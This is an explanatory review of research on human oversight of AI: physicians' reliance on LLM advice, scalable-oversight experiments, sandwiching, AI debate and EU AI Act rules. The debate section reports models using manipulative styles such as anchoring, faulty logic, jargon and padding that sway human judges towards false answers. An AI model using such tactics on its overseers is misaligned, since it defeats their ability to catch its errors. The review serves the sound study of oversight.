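The paper attributes this loss to automation bias, but the trial had no group without AI. Suppose a physician would score 70% alone and 85% with good advice. If they spotted and ignored every planted error, they would still score 15 points lower on those cases than with good advice. The trial therefore shows that errors in the advice lowered scores, but not how much of the drop came from physicians trusting the advice too much.

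In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 questions about skin conditions before seeing an AI's answer. The physicians then saw an answer from a system called CORA, judged whether its citations supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

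The table covers the cases in which either CORA or the physician was right at first, but not both.

| Physician's view of CORA's citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians resisted nearly all the wrong answers whose citations looked irrelevant, but only about a third of those whose citations looked supportive. The researchers didn't assign citation quality at random, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. CORA was also right more often on questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer (92.9%) than on the rest (65.8%).

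The counts in the study imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions. If the physicians had copied it every time, they would have done about five percentage points better than they did using their own judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials with a similar pattern, in which doctors with access to a language model did not automatically outperform the model alone.

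In some settings, wrong outputs do little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an image-reading AI, not a language model. Pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Pathologists are trained to read the same images, so they could check a prediction directly.

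*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's answers wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

### Questioning a model that usually knows more

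A dermatologist can often check an AI's answer about a rash. Scalable oversight is the search for ways for people to check AI systems that know more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested some simple methods on people who knew little about the subject.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave the probability that each answer was right, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked (a median of about seven minutes per question), and then gave a new probability. They couldn't look anything up elsewhere. The researchers had told them that the chatbot was right most of the time but not always, and had suggested ways to cross-examine it, such as restarting the conversation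 to see whether it gave the same answer. The chatbot, an early version of GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by copying its direct answers. Offering a £6 bonus for useful questioning made no significant difference.

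Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

| Group | Accuracy after the conversation | Compared with the model's 75% |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 69% | Significantly lower |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | Not significantly different |

The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers found that the arguments helped when the model's original answer was wrong. The arguments also made people less willing to move towards the model's answer. This was a disadvantage because the model was usually right, and the probabilities people gave were less accurate with the arguments than without them.

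Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model had originally been wrong (37.5%). Recchia and colleagues read these 72 conversations and found that the model had given the right answer this time in 20 of them. In another 12, the participant had made a slip, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's original mistakes, participants found a contradiction or worked out the answer from what the model told them.

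### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues' second study gave people more time and let them use the web. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on surgery, the two areas of law and Lojban translation. For each question, participants gave a probability, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, gave another probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also got a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them check its answer.

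| Group | Final accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer (control group) | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research guidelines | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

The guidelines did not help, and they made the first of two waves of participants slightly less accurate. The disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each right answer. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested lines of research were likely to be useful.

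People who saw GPT-4's answer mostly ended up about as accurate as GPT-4, even though each spent about 16 hours on research. The ten people without AI had the same average accuracy but varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have made good researchers less accurate, but ten people are too few to show this, so it is worth testing in a larger study.

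Online research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, suggesting that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. For example, a Lojban answer might translate one word correctly and still get the sentence wrong, so looking up that word gives little evidence that the sentence is right.

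Another possible explanation is that easily found web pages are misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so people who had never seen its answer might also have become more confident in the wrong one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how beliefs changed on the same questions among people who had and hadn't seen GPT-4's answer. People did move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, so their own research was of some use.

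Recchia and colleagues also point out that hiding the AI's answer may not prevent this effect. An overseer who can guess what the model would say, or who assumes that an impressive model must be right, may start with the same belief.

### Why an earlier study looked more hopeful

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports results that contrast with these. The study used a method called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable at the task than the participants but less capable than experts, who can therefore score the result. Participants chatted with a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while answering either exam questions from a test called MMLU or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read.

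| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model clearly beat both people alone and the model alone, but the results include only four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who scored far higher than the others without help (84% and 89%), because sandwiching requires participants who know less than the model. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers wouldn't see. They found little sign that people learned from these answers, since accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the task.

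Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people tended to do worse on the exam questions when the conversations were longer. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and a second dataset showed the same pattern. If cross-examination had been responsible for the success, more of it should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people used a simpler strategy, answering for themselves when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't.

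A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole result. Each exam question had four possible answers. Someone who knows 43 out of 100 answers and guesses the rest will get about 57 right, which matches people's accuracy without the model. If they instead take the model's answer to the 57 questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of those, they get 32 or 33 of them right, for a total of 75 or 76 out of 100. The actual figure was 75.4%.

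The calculation assumes that people know when they know something and that the model is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. The link between long conversations and wrong answers is also weak evidence, because people probably talk longer about difficult questions. The explanation doesn't cover the story task, where conversation length made no difference. In that task, people could check an answer by asking the model for a quotation and looking for it in the text.

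If the explanation is right for the exam questions, the advantage will shrink as models improve, because a person can contribute knowledge only where the model lacks it. Current models already have far more knowledge than the one in this study.

### Letting two models argue

Debate is the best-known proposal for overseeing a model that knows more than its judge. Two AI models defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, so that the model with the true answer usually wins.

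Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Short debates did not help people answer questions about a story. But debate beat consultancy in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, in which the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues used debaters without a hidden text, however, judges were not consistently more accurate than when they answered directly.

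Consultancy is a weak baseline in these experiments because researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges made many errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A real model would normally defend its own answer and would be right more often. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had made human judges more accurate than a consultant defending its own answer did, at least when the consultant was a modern frontier model.

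*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate with judges who held different beliefs about COVID-19, using claims about the disease. People judged 70.1% of the claims correctly with debate, while AI models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments, with 507 people, used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers recruited judges so that about half started with a false general belief about the topic.

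| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, votes of several judges weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, few enough that the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Voting did best, and letting the judges discuss the debate did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

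The style of an argument can also influence judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used one of four manipulative styles: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, using faulty logic, adding jargon or padding its argument. These styles moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 points, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which of the four styles worked.

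This may overstate how well an ordinary padded argument works, because the researchers kept only manipulations that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also found that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the gap could be because the first two stories were easier.

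Debate may also become less effective as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study that compared oversight methods in four games. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the model, but every method succeeded less often as the model grew stronger.

### Is it a bias to defer?

Following a machine that is usually right may be the best available decision. Suppose an overseer has a yes-or-no question and knows only that the model gets 75% of such questions right. The odds in favour of its answer are 3 to 1. By Bayes's rule, the overseer should reject that answer only if other evidence favours the opposite one by more than 3 to 1. In general:

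evidence needed against the model > model's accuracy ÷ (1 − model's accuracy)

If a model is right 95% of the time, the evidence must favour the other answer by more than 19 to 1 for that answer to be more likely correct, and the threshold rises to 99 to 1 if the model is right 99% of the time.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants were right 55% of the time on their own, or odds of only about 1.2 to 1. The model was right 75% of the time, or 3 to 1, so participants should have followed it unless they learned something from the conversation. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 3.8, slightly more than the factor of 3 that its record justified. Those who had read arguments for both answers multiplied the odds by 2.9, and the others by 5.0. This doesn't prove a bias, because the conversations also contained evidence and nobody had told participants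 the model's exact accuracy.

The same reasoning helps explain the radiologists' behaviour. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, a standard estimate of the system's accuracy is 11 in 12, or odds of 11 to 1. The judgement of a radiologist who is right 80% of the time is weaker evidence, at roughly 4 to 1, so it was reasonable to follow the system until they had reason to think it had become less reliable. Likewise, the physicians in Pakistan had no reason to expect errors in half of their cases.

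Deference becomes a bias when people trust a system more than its record and the other evidence justify. One sign would be ignoring a contradiction they had noticed and understood. Another would be counting support for a minor detail as support for the conclusion. People can also apply the wrong record. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 60% of the time on rare diseases. In those cases, its answer is probably wrong if the other evidence is more than 1.5 times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right.

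The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If accepting a wrong dose does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold for a model that is 95% accurate falls from 19:1 to just under 1:1. The overseer should then reject the dose if the other evidence counts against it at all, even if the dose is still probably right.

Overseers can make a good AI system worse. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *Medical Economics* describes a 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that similarly argues that doctors who supervise AI could make care worse for patients.

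### Catching rare errors

The better a model gets, the more accurate its overseer has to be. Suppose an overseer's check flags 80% of wrong answers but also 10% of right ones, so a wrong answer is 8 times as likely to be flagged as a right one. The table shows the results for 1,000 yes-or-no questions.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Accuracy if the overseer reverses every flagged answer |
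|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 200 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 73% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 89.5% |
| 99% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7% | 89.9% |

With the weakest model, the overseer should reverse every flagged answer. With the other two, doing so would lower accuracy, because most flags are false alarms. If the overseer has no other information, and accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the best policy with those two models is to accept every answer, which would show no bias but also catch no mistakes.

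A check that catches 80% of wrong answers is worth acting on only if it falsely flags less than about 4% of right answers when the model is 95% accurate, and less than 1% when the model is 99% accurate. Few of the methods in this section come close to these rates. In the conversations that Recchia and colleagues read, people caught only about a fifth of the model's mistakes by questioning it.

A second check can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. With the 95% model, the first check flags 135 answers. If another person checks those 135 equally well, they will also flag about 32 wrong answers and 9 or 10 right ones. Reversing only the answers flagged twice raises accuracy from 95% to about 97%. But if the second person relies on the same misleading web page as the first, the second flag adds little evidence that the answer is wrong.

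Rare errors also make it hard to find out how good an overseer is. A thousand answers from a model that is 99% accurate contain about ten mistakes, which is too few to tell whether an overseer who catches six is excellent or average. An organisation could test its overseers with planted mistakes, as companies test raters with questions whose answers are already known to the company. But if the planted mistakes are too common or too obvious, overseers will do better on the test than at work.

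### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and many medical devices, but not ordinary chatbot conversations. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may tend to rely on the system's output automatically or too much.

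Under the Act as adopted, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The current text of the Act shows which date is in force.

Awareness is only one of these requirements and probably can't make oversight effective on its own. Knowing that people trust machines too much doesn't help someone tell which of a hundred answers is wrong. Like a general warning, it may just make people reject more right answers along with the wrong ones.

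Experiments also found that AI errors can mislead people who have been warned or trained. Recchia and colleagues reminded people that the AI was sometimes wrong, but doing research still made them more confident in its wrong answers. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course that covered critical evaluation, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The course may have prevented some mistakes, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently.

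Evidence about individual answers seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial tested the general figure and the ratings together, so it can't show how much each contributed, but only the ratings could help a physician decide which advice to doubt.

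This kind of help makes the overseer depend on more AI. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light will be green, and a physician who has learned to trust it will have even less reason to check the answer.
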